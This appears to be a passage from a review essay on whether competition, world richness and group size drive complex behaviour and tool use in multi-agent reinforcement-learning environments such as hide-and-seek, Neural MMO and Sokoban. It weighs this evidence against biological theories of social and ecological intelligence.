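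Suarez and colleagues trained agents in worlds that held at most 16, 32, 64 or 128 of them. Crowded worlds are harder, so the researchers couldn't compare the groups by how long agents lived in their own worlds and put agents from two groups into the same world. The agents that had trained in the larger group always did better.

But this doesn't isolate the effect of the number of agents. The larger groups also had more "species", sets of up to 16 agents that share a policy, with one in the 16-agent world and eight in the 128-agent world. The merged worlds were also full of competitors, which favors agents that have trained among competitors, just as races favored drones that had trained with a rival.

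The researchers then varied the number of agents and the number of species separately on a single fixed map. With more agents, the population explored more of the map. With more species, each tended to settle in a different region. One species produced a single long path into the map, while eight produced many shorter ones.

When the maps varied, however, group size affected exploration much less. Agents from groups of every size explored well, although those from small groups still lost the tournaments. New maps evidently gave the agents a reason to explore, whereas on the fixed map that reason had come mainly from being in a large group. So the effect of having more agents depended on the physical world, and the racing drones showed the same kind of interaction.

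These experiments don't test the other half of the magnifier claim, that competition achieves little in a poor world. Suarez and colleagues changed the number of agents and whether the map varied, but they did not compare rich maps with barren ones. Instead they rely on an analogy with nature, where jungles have more biodiversity than deserts. Their measures also don't count strategies, and an agent that covers more ground may just be doing the same thing in more places.

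The sumo wrestlers don't refute the claim, since even a bare ring contained bodies with many joints for competition to work on.

### Sixty thousand agents and no contest

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) removed the reward altogether in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. Their agents live on a grid of up to about a million cells and need water, energy and biomass, a building material. In the largest worlds, the population exceeded 60,000. An agent with enough spare resources can produce a slightly mutated copy of itself. Agents die if they run out of resources, if another agent kills them, or eventually from old age. Policies that lead to more offspring become more common.

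On a map with sea on one side and a beach on the other, early agents wandered onto land, failed to find their way back to the water and died, leaving their biomass behind. In one run, this nearly doubled the biomass on land within 50,000 timesteps. The sea then had too little biomass left to support the population, which died out after about 185,000 timesteps.

These agents had no sense of direction. When Bejjani and colleagues gave them a compass, some learned to walk inland, collect biomass and return to the water. The researchers call this mining and count it when the free biomass on land falls at least 10 percent below its peak. The table shows how many of four runs met that threshold.

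| World size (cells) | Starting population | Mining with a compass | Mining without a compass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The paper's abstract describes some behaviors as appearing only at large scale. For mining, this holds only without a compass, and the evidence is a single run. With a compass, mining also appeared in the smallest worlds, though less reliably. In a larger set of 192 runs, moving from the 128-cell to the 512-cell world multiplied the rate at which populations began mining by about 6, and adding a compass multiplied it by about 35. Over this range, what agents could sense therefore affected mining more than the size of their world did.

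The researchers tested whether large worlds appear more reliable only because they average over many small ones. They compared 4 large worlds with 16 medium and 64 small ones, giving each group the same total area and the same total number of starting agents. Mining appeared in all 4 large worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones, but it was unreliable in the small ones, where many populations died out.

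This rules out averaging, but there is still a fairly simple explanation. If each small patch has a 20 percent chance of producing the first miners, a world made of 16 such patches has a 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97 percent, chance that at least one patch will produce them. Their descendants can then spread to the other patches, whereas separate small worlds can't share a discovery. Bejjani and colleagues similarly suggest that larger populations benefit from trying more mutations. They add that successful mutants take longer to spread across a large world, which preserves variety.

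Another pair of experiments comes close to separating the effect of the number of agents from that of the world's richness. In the 256-cell world, varying the starting population from 128 to 8,192 had no clear effect on mining. Within 50,000 timesteps, every population had moved toward the number that the resources could support. Varying how much biomass the world contained or how quickly it produced energy changed mining and survival considerably. Surviving populations peaked at 1,608 agents on average when one sixteenth of the cells started with biomass, compared with 5,353 when half did. The populations that started with more biomass also discovered mining more consistently.

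Richer worlds also contain more agents, and therefore more competition and more mutations, so this result is not clear evidence for ecological pressure alone. The resources may have had their effect partly by increasing the number of agents. The biomass on the beach was there mostly because earlier agents had died on it, so mining addressed a physical problem that the population had created.

Predation also depended on both agents and physical rules. In a world that was all ocean, agents could kill any others in a small area in front of them. At the 512-cell size, agents with vision attacked about a third as often as those without, but killed about 0.75 agents per attack, compared with 0.38 for those without. When the researchers halved the damage of an attack in a smaller ocean, attacks no longer killed outright, and agents attacked less often and did not become as good at it. There were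 still other agents to eat, but the rule change had made hunting them less worthwhile.

### Tools that somebody else made

Other agents can also help by leaving useful things behind. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) trained four agents in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. The agents gather wood, stone and metal, make tools, find food and avoid monsters. They earn a point the first time they complete each of 22 achievements, and many achievements depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent needs a crafting table to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine stone.

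Agents trained in a group scored about the same overall as agents trained alone, but they were more likely to reach harder achievements, such as placing a furnace or collecting coal. Ye and colleagues attribute this to sharing tools. An agent that finds a crafting table can skip making one and move on to the next achievement. Agents had placed the crafting table they used themselves less than 10 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent if they picked tables without regard to who had made them.

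This explanation is plausible, but there may be others. For instance, monsters in this world respond only to the nearest player, so companions may draw some of them away. Training a group whose members could use only their own tables would test the explanation directly, but the researchers did not do this.

The agents did not seem to learn by watching. Ye and colleagues placed a new agent among trained experts that it could either see or not see. The agent could use the experts' tools in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of observation. Agents that couldn't see the experts completed 15.44 achievements on average, while those that could completed 14.44, or 15.44 with an added training signal meant to encourage social learning. But the experts completed only 15.84, so the agents that couldn't see them had little left to learn from watching.

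In the Minecraft-like world, other agents contributed mainly by changing the physical surroundings. Similarly, in hide-and-seek, seekers climbed onto boxes using ramps that the hiders had locked at the edge of the arena. The hiders didn't mean to help, and the four agents in the Minecraft-like world had no reason to help either.

*TerraLingua* (2026) simulates a society in which objects outlast their makers. Its agents are language models that need energy, have limited lifespans, and can write texts that later agents find and revise. The researchers report division of labor, attempts at government, and families of texts that build on earlier ones. As in *AgentGarten*, though, the agents start with a great deal of human knowledge.

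### When competition produces little

Ye and colleagues also made their world more competitive by letting agents attack each other. An agent gained 1 point for an attack and lost 0.5 for being attacked. The agents then completed fewer achievements, and Ye and colleagues contrast this with the claim in *Neural MMO* that competition drives complex behavior.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In *Neural MMO*, agents compete because food is scarce, and the skills that help against rivals also help them survive. In the Minecraft-like world, one attack earned as much reward as a new achievement, and an agent could attack repeatedly but complete each achievement only once. The agents may have spent their time on whatever earned the most reward. They also stayed farther apart, which gave them fewer chances to watch one another.

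*Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (Fanti, 2023) is a more striking case because its world resembles hide-and-seek in many ways. It is a flat arena with realistic physics, where disc-shaped agents can fight, collect healing items and, in some versions, place or break boxes. A circular safe zone keeps shrinking, and agents outside it lose health. Fanti trained agents for 10 million timesteps in each of eight versions with different objects, rewards and teams.

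The agents learned to follow the safe zone and pick up healing items, although not always reliably. Beyond that, Fanti found only two strategies. In some versions the agents avoided attacking each other, and in most of the others they spread out across the arena. The agents placed boxes at most about once per game and never built anything like a fort.

The peaceful agents had good reason not to fight. They earned a point for every timestep they stayed alive, and in their versions the game ended when only one agent was left, so killing the opponent also stopped the killer from earning more points. In the most competitive version a kill earned 100 points, but an early kill still meant giving up the points for the remaining timesteps, and a fight risked a 100-point penalty for dying. Unlike the teams in hide-and-seek, Fanti's agents could both do well by leaving each other alone, so they put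 little pressure on each other to invent anything.

The physical rules also gave the agents few reasons to plan ahead. Health had no upper limit, so an agent gained nothing by saving a healing item or giving it to a teammate. Fanti suspects the controls made precise movement difficult. In the team versions, unlike in hide-and-seek, a careless agent did not directly lower its team's score.

Training may also have stopped too early. Ten million timesteps amount to about 42,000 games of hide-and-seek, while Baker and colleagues' hiders began to build forts only after about 25 million games. Fanti acknowledges the much smaller scale and suggests training on fewer versions in future. The result shows that competing agents and movable boxes don't quickly lead to tool use in every world, but it can't show what longer training would have produced.

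The table can't rank the worlds by how much complexity they produced, because these studies used very different measures and several did not measure complexity directly.

| World | How agents affect each other | Measure | What grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo and three other duels | One-on-one contests | Descriptions of behavior; win rates | Blocking, ducking, kicking and feints, after an initial reward for movement |
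| Predator and prey robots | Pursuit between two evolving species | Average change in speed | Complexity score, but only with methods that held back some opponents |
| Neural MMO | Competition for food; combat | Share of the map explored; survival in merged worlds | Exploration, mainly on a fixed map; separate territories; ability to survive among rivals |
| Evolving grid world | Shared resources; predation; no set contest | Biomass removed from land; kills per attack | Trips inland for biomass; foraging and hunting by sight |
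| Minecraft-like world | Separate goals; shared tools | Achievements out of 22 | Harder achievements, with little change in the total |
| Shrinking safe zone | Survival, alone or in teams | Items used; kills; descriptions of behavior | Avoiding fights; spreading out |

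## Did the agents learn what tools are for?

A hider that drags a box into a doorway and locks it there has done something useful with the box. Baker and colleagues come close to saying that it also knows what boxes are for when they write that agents "intentionally change their environment to suit their needs". Their claim could mean that the agents used objects as tools, that they learned a skill they could apply elsewhere, or that they plan. The evidence for tool use is good, the evidence for a transferable skill is mixed, and the experiment did not test for planning.

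### Tool use as biologists define it

The most influential definition in animal research comes from *Animal Tool Behavior*, a 2011 catalog by Shumaker, Walkup and Beck. Colbourne, Auersperg and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory*, quote it in full. Under this definition, an animal uses a tool if it meets four conditions:

- It employs an object from its surroundings that is loose, or attached but still movable.
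- The object helps it change the form, position or condition of another object, another organism or itself.
- It holds and directly manipulates the object, either during use or beforehand.
- It is responsible for the object's "proper and effective orientation".

Forts meet all four criteria. The boxes are loose, the hiders drag them into position, and the result changes the hiders' own condition from visible to hidden. The catalog's 22 modes of tool use include one for this, called "block". *Data-Driven Inference Reveals Distinct and Conserved Dynamic Pathways of Tool Use Emergence* (Johnston and Røyrvik, 2020) reports that badgers and naked mole rats plug burrows and tunnels, and that elephants plug water holes they have dug so that rivals can't drink from them.

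Ramps also count as tools, under the mode called "prop-climb". A seeker drags the ramp to the wall, lines it up and uses it to change its own position.

A surfed box also counts as a tool, since the seeker holds it throughout the ride and the ride moves the seeker. But the ramp the seeker climbs to get onto the box is part of the landscape rather than the seeker's tool, because the hiders put it there and the seeker neither holds nor positions it. The same ramp is a tool when a seeker drags it to a fort.

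Ramp defense and surf defense are less clear cases of tool use. A hider that locks a ramp at the edge of the arena stops the seekers from using a tool but does not use the ramp, just as someone who hides a burglar's ladder has not used the ladder. The hiders still use tools in these phases to build forts, but the new behavior is closer to ordinary object handling.

Stricter definitions would exclude more. St. Amant and Horton's requires a changing mechanical interaction between the tool and its target. Qin, Brawer and Scassellati (2023), in *Robot tool use*, point out that stacking boxes to reach bananas fails this test because the boxes stay put once stacked. A locked fort would presumably fail for the same reason. Colbourne and colleagues favor a still narrower concept, "tooling", in which the user grasps an object and uses body and object as a single system to act on a target. Tooling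 excludes propping and climbing, and covers only 81 of the 201 kinds of tool use they identified in the catalog. Box surfing comes closest, since the seeker holds the box and moves with it as one body, but the box doesn't act on anything else.

The definition matters because people take the word "tool" to imply mental abilities. *Impacted Bones*, a 2026 article on tool use in early human ancestors, warns that the interpretation of a primate's cognitive abilities may vary with the definition. The 2011 catalog deliberately leaves cognition aside. *Response*, part of an exchange about whether dogs that chew sticks are using tools, quotes the researcher Call, who describes tool use as "a very broad functional category" with differing mental processes behind it. Antlions, for example, are insects that throw sand to capture prey in much the same way in every context.

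Biologists call the antlion's behavior stereotyped tool use, as opposed to flexible tool use, which an individual learns and can adapt to new situations. The hide-and-seek agents learned to use tools, but only in one game with one purpose, so learning alone doesn't show that their tool use is flexible.

Qin and colleagues' definition of tool use requires "purposeful manipulations", and they think a robot should understand how its behavior connects to the goal as well as behave usefully. They illustrate this with a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. A hider is much like the rat, since it came to push boxes more often in training because reward followed. An experimenter has to change the task to find out whether the hider learned anything more general.

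### Five tests outside the game

Baker and colleagues built five transfer tests. Each gives a single agent a new task with the same kinds of objects, observations and actions as hide-and-seek. They compared networks trained in hide-and-seek with two baselines: networks that started from random parameters, and networks trained to seek novelty by count-based exploration.

In four of the tests, all three groups then trained on the new task, which showed whether hide-and-seek had given its agents a head start. For Object Counting, the researchers instead froze the network and trained only a small classifier to read the answer from the network's memory.

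| Test | What the agent has to do | How hide-and-seek training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes slide left or right behind walls, and report much later how many went each way | Slightly worse than novelty training |
| Lock and Return | Find a box among six connected rooms, lock it and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get between three rooms without doors | Slightly better than both baselines |
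| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Shelter Construction | Surround a fixed cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as random parameters, but slightly slower learning |

Object Counting tests for object permanence, the sense that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. The agent can't move, so it can't check. Always answering "three on each side" would be right about 31 percent of the time, so the classifier needs retained information about what the agent saw to do much better.

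Sequential Lock also depends on memory. The boxes can only be locked in a certain order, and the agent doesn't know which of the 24 possible orders is correct. If it remembers what it has tried, it makes at most six failed attempts: three to find the first box, two for the second and one for the third. An agent that forgets can repeat the same mistake until its 120 timesteps run out. Sequential Lock is also the only test with ramps, so it comes closest to what the seekers had practiced.

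Hide-and-seek training gave no advantage in Shelter Construction, the task where it should have helped most. The agent has three long boxes and five square ones to shelter a cylinder, and it loses a little reward for each of 100 lines of sight that reach the cylinder from the surrounding walls. Hiders had blocked lines of sight with boxes for hundreds of millions of games, but a network trained from scratch reached the same final reward slightly sooner.

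Baker and colleagues describe the results as mixed and the differences as "not drastic". They believe hide-and-seek produced skills that are "entangled and difficult to fine-tune". They conjecture that the successes came from reusing features, which are the network's internal representations of things such as the positions of boxes and walls. Doing better on the other tests would have required the network to reuse whole skills, which is harder.

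A skill could become tied to the conditions in which the agent learned it. In hide-and-seek, hiders build during the preparation phase, around themselves, and with seekers in the arena. A network can learn "when the preparation clock is running, drag boxes toward the place where I will hide" without learning to drag boxes independently of the clock. The transfer tests have no preparation phase, and the researchers set the inputs that describe it to zero. The researchers also place what the agent must protect away from the agent itself. A hider whose building depends on its usual cues may not build at all until further training links the behavior to new ones.

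The design of the tests also made it harder for finished skills to carry over than for learned features. Before training the agents on a new task, the researchers reset the final dense layer of each network to random values. The network kept most of what it had learned about representing the arena, but it could no longer simply repeat its hide-and-seek behavior.

The rewards may also have hidden some of the benefit. In Lock and Return and Sequential Lock, the agent earned reward for every bit of progress toward the next target, so an untrained network got plenty of guidance and could catch up quickly. If a test rewarded only the finished task, any advantage from already knowing how to carry a box would have more room to appear. Most of the comparisons also rest on three training runs per group, or six for Construction from Blueprint, which is few for differences this small.

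### What improved along the way

Baker and colleagues repeated the tests with networks saved during each of the six phases. If learning to build forts gave the agents a general building skill, networks from the fort-building phase onward should do better at construction than earlier ones.

The agents didn't learn what tools are for. On the two construction tests, networks from the running and chasing phase, which had not yet used any tools, did about as well as networks from later phases. So even on Construction from Blueprint, where hide-and-seek training helped, the advantage probably didn't come from learning to use tools.

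Memory for places did improve on Lock and Return, where performance rose with every phase and networks from the last phase did 20 percent better than networks from the first. Hide-and-seek gives agents good reason to develop this memory, because they need it to use a box or ramp that has gone out of view. But the later networks had also played hundreds of millions more games, so the improvement might have come from practice at getting around the arena. Comparing them with networks that had spent as many games only running and chasing would test this.

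The strangest result was in Object Counting. Networks from the first phase did much better than every baseline and every later phase, which shows that a network can lose a general ability with further training, even as its strategies become more complex. One possible reason is that everyone is moving in the first phase, so it helps a seeker to keep track of hiders that have just disappeared behind a wall. Once the hiders sit still in forts, the seekers have less need to track moving things they can't see.

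Similarly, among the novelty-trained networks, those that had learned to handle boxes best did better than the others on three of the five tests, but worse at counting. Baker and colleagues suspect that counting depends on something other than how skilled an agent is with objects.

### More of the same objects

The agents adapted better when only the number of hiders or objects changed. Baker and colleagues put trained agents, without further training, into arenas with 4 to 6 hiders instead of 1 to 3, or with 3 or 4 ramps instead of 2. The hiders' reward fell only gradually in both cases, and it hardly fell when there were more boxes than in training.

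These changes make hiding harder, because seekers can spot any additional hider and use any additional ramp to get in. The gradual decline therefore suggests that the hiders had not memorized a routine for exactly two ramps. A hider that has locked two ramps and still sees a third apparently tends to deal with that one too.

The network's design helps here because it accepts any number of ramps. The hiders' reward is also a slightly lenient measure, because it depends on the seekers, who were in an unfamiliar game too. If both sides had got worse by the same amount, the reward could have stayed much the same.

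The agents can thus apply the skill to more objects, but there is little sign that they can use it for new purposes. A hider can secure more ramps than it met in training, but that training gives it no advantage when it has to hide a cylinder. By the biologists' distinction, this places the agents somewhere between an antlion and a chimpanzee, probably closer to the antlion.

### Why a useful sequence isn't a plan

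Some of the agents' behavior looks deliberate. In the quadrant arena, one hider pulls the ramp into the room while the other drags a box out of a corner and passes it to its teammate. In the food-protection game, two hiders push the seekers into a corner while a third follows at a distance. Once the seekers are cornered, the third hider quickly fetches a box to trap them there, without blocking its teammates' way out.

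A person who did this would almost certainly have a plan. For a trained network, there is another explanation. Consider a hider that defends against ramps by following four reactions:

1. If the seekers are still frozen and a loose ramp is nearby, grab it.
2. If holding a ramp, move toward the edge of the arena.
3. If holding a ramp at the edge, lock it.
4. If no loose ramps remain, fetch a box for the fort.

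Each action creates the situation that triggers the next. The hider secures the ramps and builds its fort in a sensible order, but it never imagines a seeker on a ramp or compares alternatives. That comparison happened during training, which strengthened the actions that had led to promising positions.

If a network itself searched over possible actions or plans while playing, looking for those that serve some objective, it would be a learned optimizer. The difference between such a planner and a set of reactions would matter most in a new situation. If the usual first step is wrong there, a planner could notice the problem in advance, while a set of reactions can fail. But watching more games won't settle which kind of network it is, because a large enough set of reactions can cover a great many situations.

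The seekers' slow discovery of box surfing is weak evidence that they weren't planning. They played about 270 million games with all the necessary actions available before they combined them. A planner that understood how grabbing and moving work might have found the combination sooner. But it might also have missed it, since an agent can only plan with the physics it has learned, and the seekers had hardly ever stood on a box.

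### What planning looks like from the inside

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found planning inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Like the hide-and-seek agents, this network learned from reward, and nobody gave it a model of how its world works or a procedure for looking ahead.

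Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. The agent has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them guide its actions.

They used linear probes to look for plans. These are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted how the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the network's activity contained information about the agent's future actions that a simple classifier couldn't get from the board alone.

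When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some puzzles, the network started on an obvious route, then switched to a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. This evidence for evaluation comes from individual examples, but a broader test also supports it. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five moves, its internal plan became closer to what it eventually did.

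The best evidence that the plans guide behavior comes from changing them. Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then altered the network's activity so that squares on the short route carried the pattern for "never" and the start of the long route carried the pattern for the appropriate direction. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8 percent of cases, compared with 27.8 percent for random changes of similar size. It pushed a box along the long route in 80.6 percent of cases, compared with 4.1 percent for random changes. The effect was weaker in the first layer, where the agent pushed the box along the long route in 56.2 percent of cases, compared with 31.5 percent.

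The plans also developed during training along with the network's ability to benefit from extra computing time. The better the probes could read a plan from a saved version of the network, the more additional puzzles that version solved when given that time.

It is less certain whether this makes the network an optimizer in the full sense. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also finds a plan that drives behavior in the same kind of network, but concludes that the network does not generate several complete plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value, though it may search by some other rule. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces the planning to the network's individual filters to work out the algorithm.

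For hide-and-seek, the equivalent evidence would be a probe that could identify, early in the preparation phase, which box a hider will put in which doorway. The experimenter would then change the hider's internal prediction and see whether it fetches a different box. It would also help to know whether hiders build better forts if they first stand still for a few timesteps with the clock stopped.

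The Sokoban result makes planning in hide-and-seek more plausible than it would have seemed in 2019, since it shows that ordinary reward training can produce planning. But there are reasons to expect less planning in hide-and-seek. In Sokoban, a single careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable, whereas a hider can unlock a badly placed box and move it. The Sokoban network also performs three rounds of internal computation before each move and keeps separate activations for each square of the grid. The hide-and-seek network averages its information about all objects into one summary. These differences may not be decisive, because Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in other networks, including one without the extra rounds of computation. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

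### Players that already knew about ramps

The agents in *AgentGarten* raise the opposite problem, since they knew about ramps before their first game. They are instances of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, whose training data may have included accounts of the 2019 experiment. They still had to learn how to move a ramp to a wall and use it to climb over.

In the one-against-one game, the hider first arranges the arena and then hands control to the seeker. The agents act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, an agent reviews its programs and the images it saw, works out what went wrong, and adds to its playbook, a collection of short files with one lesson each. The playbooks started empty.

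The newer agents built shelters by round 4 and used ramps by round 10, after at most 20 and 50 games. The 2019 agents needed about 25 million and 100 million. Measured by games played, the newer agents learned more than a million times faster. *AgentGarten* calls this "a substantial gain in learning efficiency" in its abstract, although its main text warns against taking a direct ratio.

The warning is right, because the 2019 agents began with random parameters and their 25 million games include learning to move, while the count for the newer agents leaves out everything the model learned in pretraining. It also leaves out the reasoning between games, when an agent can learn from one failure what a 2019 agent would have needed a great many to learn. However, the 2019 agents had the advantage of receiving exact positions and velocities, which the newer agents had to work out from pictures.

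The milestones also measure different things. Baker and colleagues date a strategy from when it became established in the agents' behavior, averaged over three training runs, while *AgentGarten* reports when a strategy appeared in a single run. One ramp crossing in round 10 doesn't show that the seekers could do it reliably.

The newer agents provide better evidence of knowing what a tool is for. After a single leap fell short, one seeker moved the ramp closer to the wall, which is the right correction if the agent understands that the ramp has to bridge a distance. This is only one episode, but a researcher could test it further by changing a note about ramps in the playbook and seeing whether the seeker's behavior changes, much as Bush and colleagues changed the plans inside the Sokoban network.

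### Practice without a rival

The *AgentGarten* run can't show whether the agents needed each other to improve, because it had no condition without an opponent. Both sides played against opponents that were changing, since the seekers were also revising their notes while the hiders got better at closing entrances. Either side might have improved as quickly against an opponent that never learned.

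Some indirect evidence suggests that the agents might have learned what tools are for. The researchers used the same cycle of playing, reviewing and taking notes in four worlds without an adversary. The agent worked alone in two of them and with a cooperating partner in the other two. The table shows the result of each round.

| World | Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
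| Keeping a dog engaged for a minute | Engagement score | 13 | 14 | 19 | 19 |
| Two cars swapping ends of a one-lane bridge | Seconds needed (lower is better) | 71 | 68 | 45 | 41 |
| Two dogs herding four sheep into a pen | Score out of 100 | 60 | 90.1 | 87.6 | 88.3 |
| A wheel loader clearing and delivering rocks | Score out of 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 90.9 |

All four results were better in the last round than in the first, so this way of learning doesn't depend on a rival. But each number comes from a single episode, so the individual numbers are unreliable. For example, the loader scored 0 in its second round and 90.9 in its fourth, and we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning and how much from an easier starting position.

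These worlds also differ from hide-and-seek because each has a fixed goal that the agents get better at reaching. Once all four sheep are in the pen, the agents can only improve their time. Nothing in the world makes the old solution fail, as the seekers did when they climbed into the forts. The results therefore suggest that pretrained agents can learn to handle a ramp or a wheel loader without competition, but they don't show whether the agents would keep inventing new strategies. A simple test would be to rerun *AgentGarten*'s hide-and-seek with a seeker that keeps its first playbook throughout, and see how many new strategies the hiders still invent.

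## Do the opponents count as social pressure?

A seeker with a fixed strategy would still respond to a fleeing hider by chasing it, much as a hawk chases a mouse, but few people would call the relationship between hawk and mouse social. The seekers in hide-and-seek do learn, but it's still unclear whether they count as social. The answer affects which theory of animal intelligence the experiment supports.

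The seekers exert social pressure if the term covers any agent whose behavior responds to one's own, but then so do predators such as hawks. Biologists' social hypotheses mainly concern members of an animal's own group, with whom it cooperates as well as competes. *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* describes predation as "a key ecological factor". Hide-and-seek looks like a simulation of predators and prey, so by that usage its six phases would be evidence for the ecological side.

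### Predators and rival groups

Predation also complicates the evidence for the social theory, because it may favor both large brains and life in groups (Van der Bijl and Kolm, 2016, *Why direct effects of predation complicate the social brain hypothesis*). The two would then occur together even if living in a group made no demands on the brain.

There is some evidence that predation directly affects brain size. In guppies bred for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies, the large-brained females survived longer among predators. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* (van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues, 2015) cites an analysis of 623 predator-prey pairs of fishes, in which the brain sizes of predators and prey were correlated and the prey had relatively larger brains. But the effect isn't universal. According to the title of a killifish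 study, *Increased juvenile predation is not associated with evolved differences* in adult brain size.

Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, describe the social brain hypothesis as having two steps. Primates live in groups to solve their main ecological problem, predation, and they need large brains to hold those groups together. In this sense, they write, even the social brain hypothesis is ecological. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, compares 31 pairs of primate species and finds that those relying on large groups rather than large bodies for defense tend to have larger brains. His measure of predation risk is rough, since it depends on how much a species lives on the ground.

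These accounts disagree about whether predators affect the brain directly or through the group. Hide-and-seek can only show a direct effect. The game fixes the size of each team, so hiders can't respond to better seekers by forming larger groups, and even a lone hider needs a fort. If the seekers count as predators, the experiment is closer to the alternative that van der Bijl and Kolm raise than to the social brain hypothesis.

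Wooster, Whiting and colleagues, in *Predator-prey interactions as drivers of cognitive evolution*, would put predation in a category of its own. Their predatory intelligence hypothesis is that predators and prey push each other toward better cognition in an arms race. They think the ecological hypothesis focuses on food and variable environments and leaves out how predators select for cognition in prey. They place cooperative hunting on the border with the social hypothesis because the hunters have to keep track of one another as well as the prey. A team of two or three seekers would fall on the same border.

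The seekers also resemble rivals from a neighboring group. Ashton, Kennedy and Radford (2020), in *Interactions with conspecific outsiders as drivers of cognitive evolution*, argue that research on social intelligence has neglected such outsiders, members of the same species from outside one's group. They call the ability to deal with outsiders "Napoleonic" intelligence and name three ways outsiders differ from predators. The table applies these differences to the seekers.

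| | Predators | Outsiders of the same species | Seekers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they bring | Only threats | Threats and opportunities, such as mates | Only threats |
| Can they take over a mate or breeding position? | No | Yes | No |
| Who plays which role? | One species hunts, the other flees | Either side can threaten the other | Fixed within a game, but one network learns both roles |

The seekers match predators in the first two rows. A seeker can never benefit a hider, because one team's gain is exactly the other's loss. In the third row, the seekers are closer to outsiders because they share a network with the hiders, whereas a fox can't pass on its hunting skills to rabbits. But the six phases also appeared without a shared network, so they don't depend on this resemblance.

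Even if the seekers count as outsiders, biology offers little evidence so far that contact with outsiders improves cognition. In *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine*, Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2026) say they know of only one earlier test of this link in non-human animals. It covered 104 primate species and found larger brains in those whose home ranges overlapped more. Blackburn and colleagues observed 89 wild adult magpies from 16 groups for about 428 hours and gave them four cognitive tasks with food rewards. Birds that encountered other groups more often did no better on the tasks. However, they showed a larger difference in their responses to recorded songs of one intruder and of three, so experience with outsiders may go with a skill that is useful in those encounters without improving cognition in general.

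### Opponents who hide information

The philosopher Kim Sterelny gives a better reason to separate opponents from terrain. Spurrett's *The Extended Cuckoo* explains the distinctions Sterelny draws in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). An animal can rely on simple cues in a *transparent* environment, but in a *translucent* one, the cues it can detect correspond to what matters only in complicated ways. An environment is *hostile* when other living things with competing interests cause this difficulty.

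For example, some ants carry their dead out of the nest when they detect oleic acid, which decaying ants give off. This works as long as no other animal fakes the cue. Male fireflies look for the flashes of females of their own species, but females of the genus *Photuris* imitate these flashes and eat the males that come. Sterelny argues that such simple responses are easy to exploit, so animals in a hostile world benefit from storing information and relying less on any single cue.

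Hide-and-seek is hostile in this sense. The teams compete over what the seekers can see. A fixed wall may hide a hider from a seeker, but the arena generator didn't put it there for that purpose. Hiders put a box in a doorway because blocking the view earned them reward, and if seekers find a way around it, training will change where the hiders put it.

The game covers only part of what Sterelny means, though. Browne, in *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, explains that animals both withhold good information from their rivals and give them false information. Hiders withhold information, but they have no signals to fake. The kicker that Bansal and colleagues trained came closer to deception when it feinted.

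Hostility is a good reason to treat opponents differently from ramps, but it doesn't make them social in the biologists' sense. Sterelny's examples include hostility between species, such as *Photuris* females preying on other species and a cuckoo chick getting a reed warbler to feed it. In 1996, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith used an even broader category. He argued that cognition helps agents deal with complexity in their environment, which includes other agents. On his view, the question is which part of the environment was complex and in what way.

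*Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition* (Papineau, 2004) reports Sterelny's conjecture that belief-like representations, which can guide different behavior in different circumstances, may have appeared only when great apes began to keep track of one another's mental states. If Sterelny is right, the difference between predators and companions becomes important again, because predators alone might never produce such representations.

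Papineau doubts that it came so late. Sterelny's own first example is a vervet monkey that recognizes a martial eagle and may hide, get ready to fight or just become more alert, depending on the situation. Papineau prefers to ask whether the same representation can serve different motives. An animal might use the sight of a fruit tree to find shade when hot and food when hungry. OpenAI's shared network could conceivably pass this test, since it uses a box as a barrier when hiding and as a vehicle when seeking. Researchers would have to look inside the network to check whether the same representation of the box guides both uses.

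### Teammates

A hider's teammates fit the social hypothesis better than the seekers do, because they belong to its group and it does better if it takes account of what they are doing. Baker and colleagues report that hiders often each bring their own box to where they are building a fort. When defending against box surfing, teams of two lock 25 percent more boxes during preparation than a lone hider, and teams of three lock 36 percent more.

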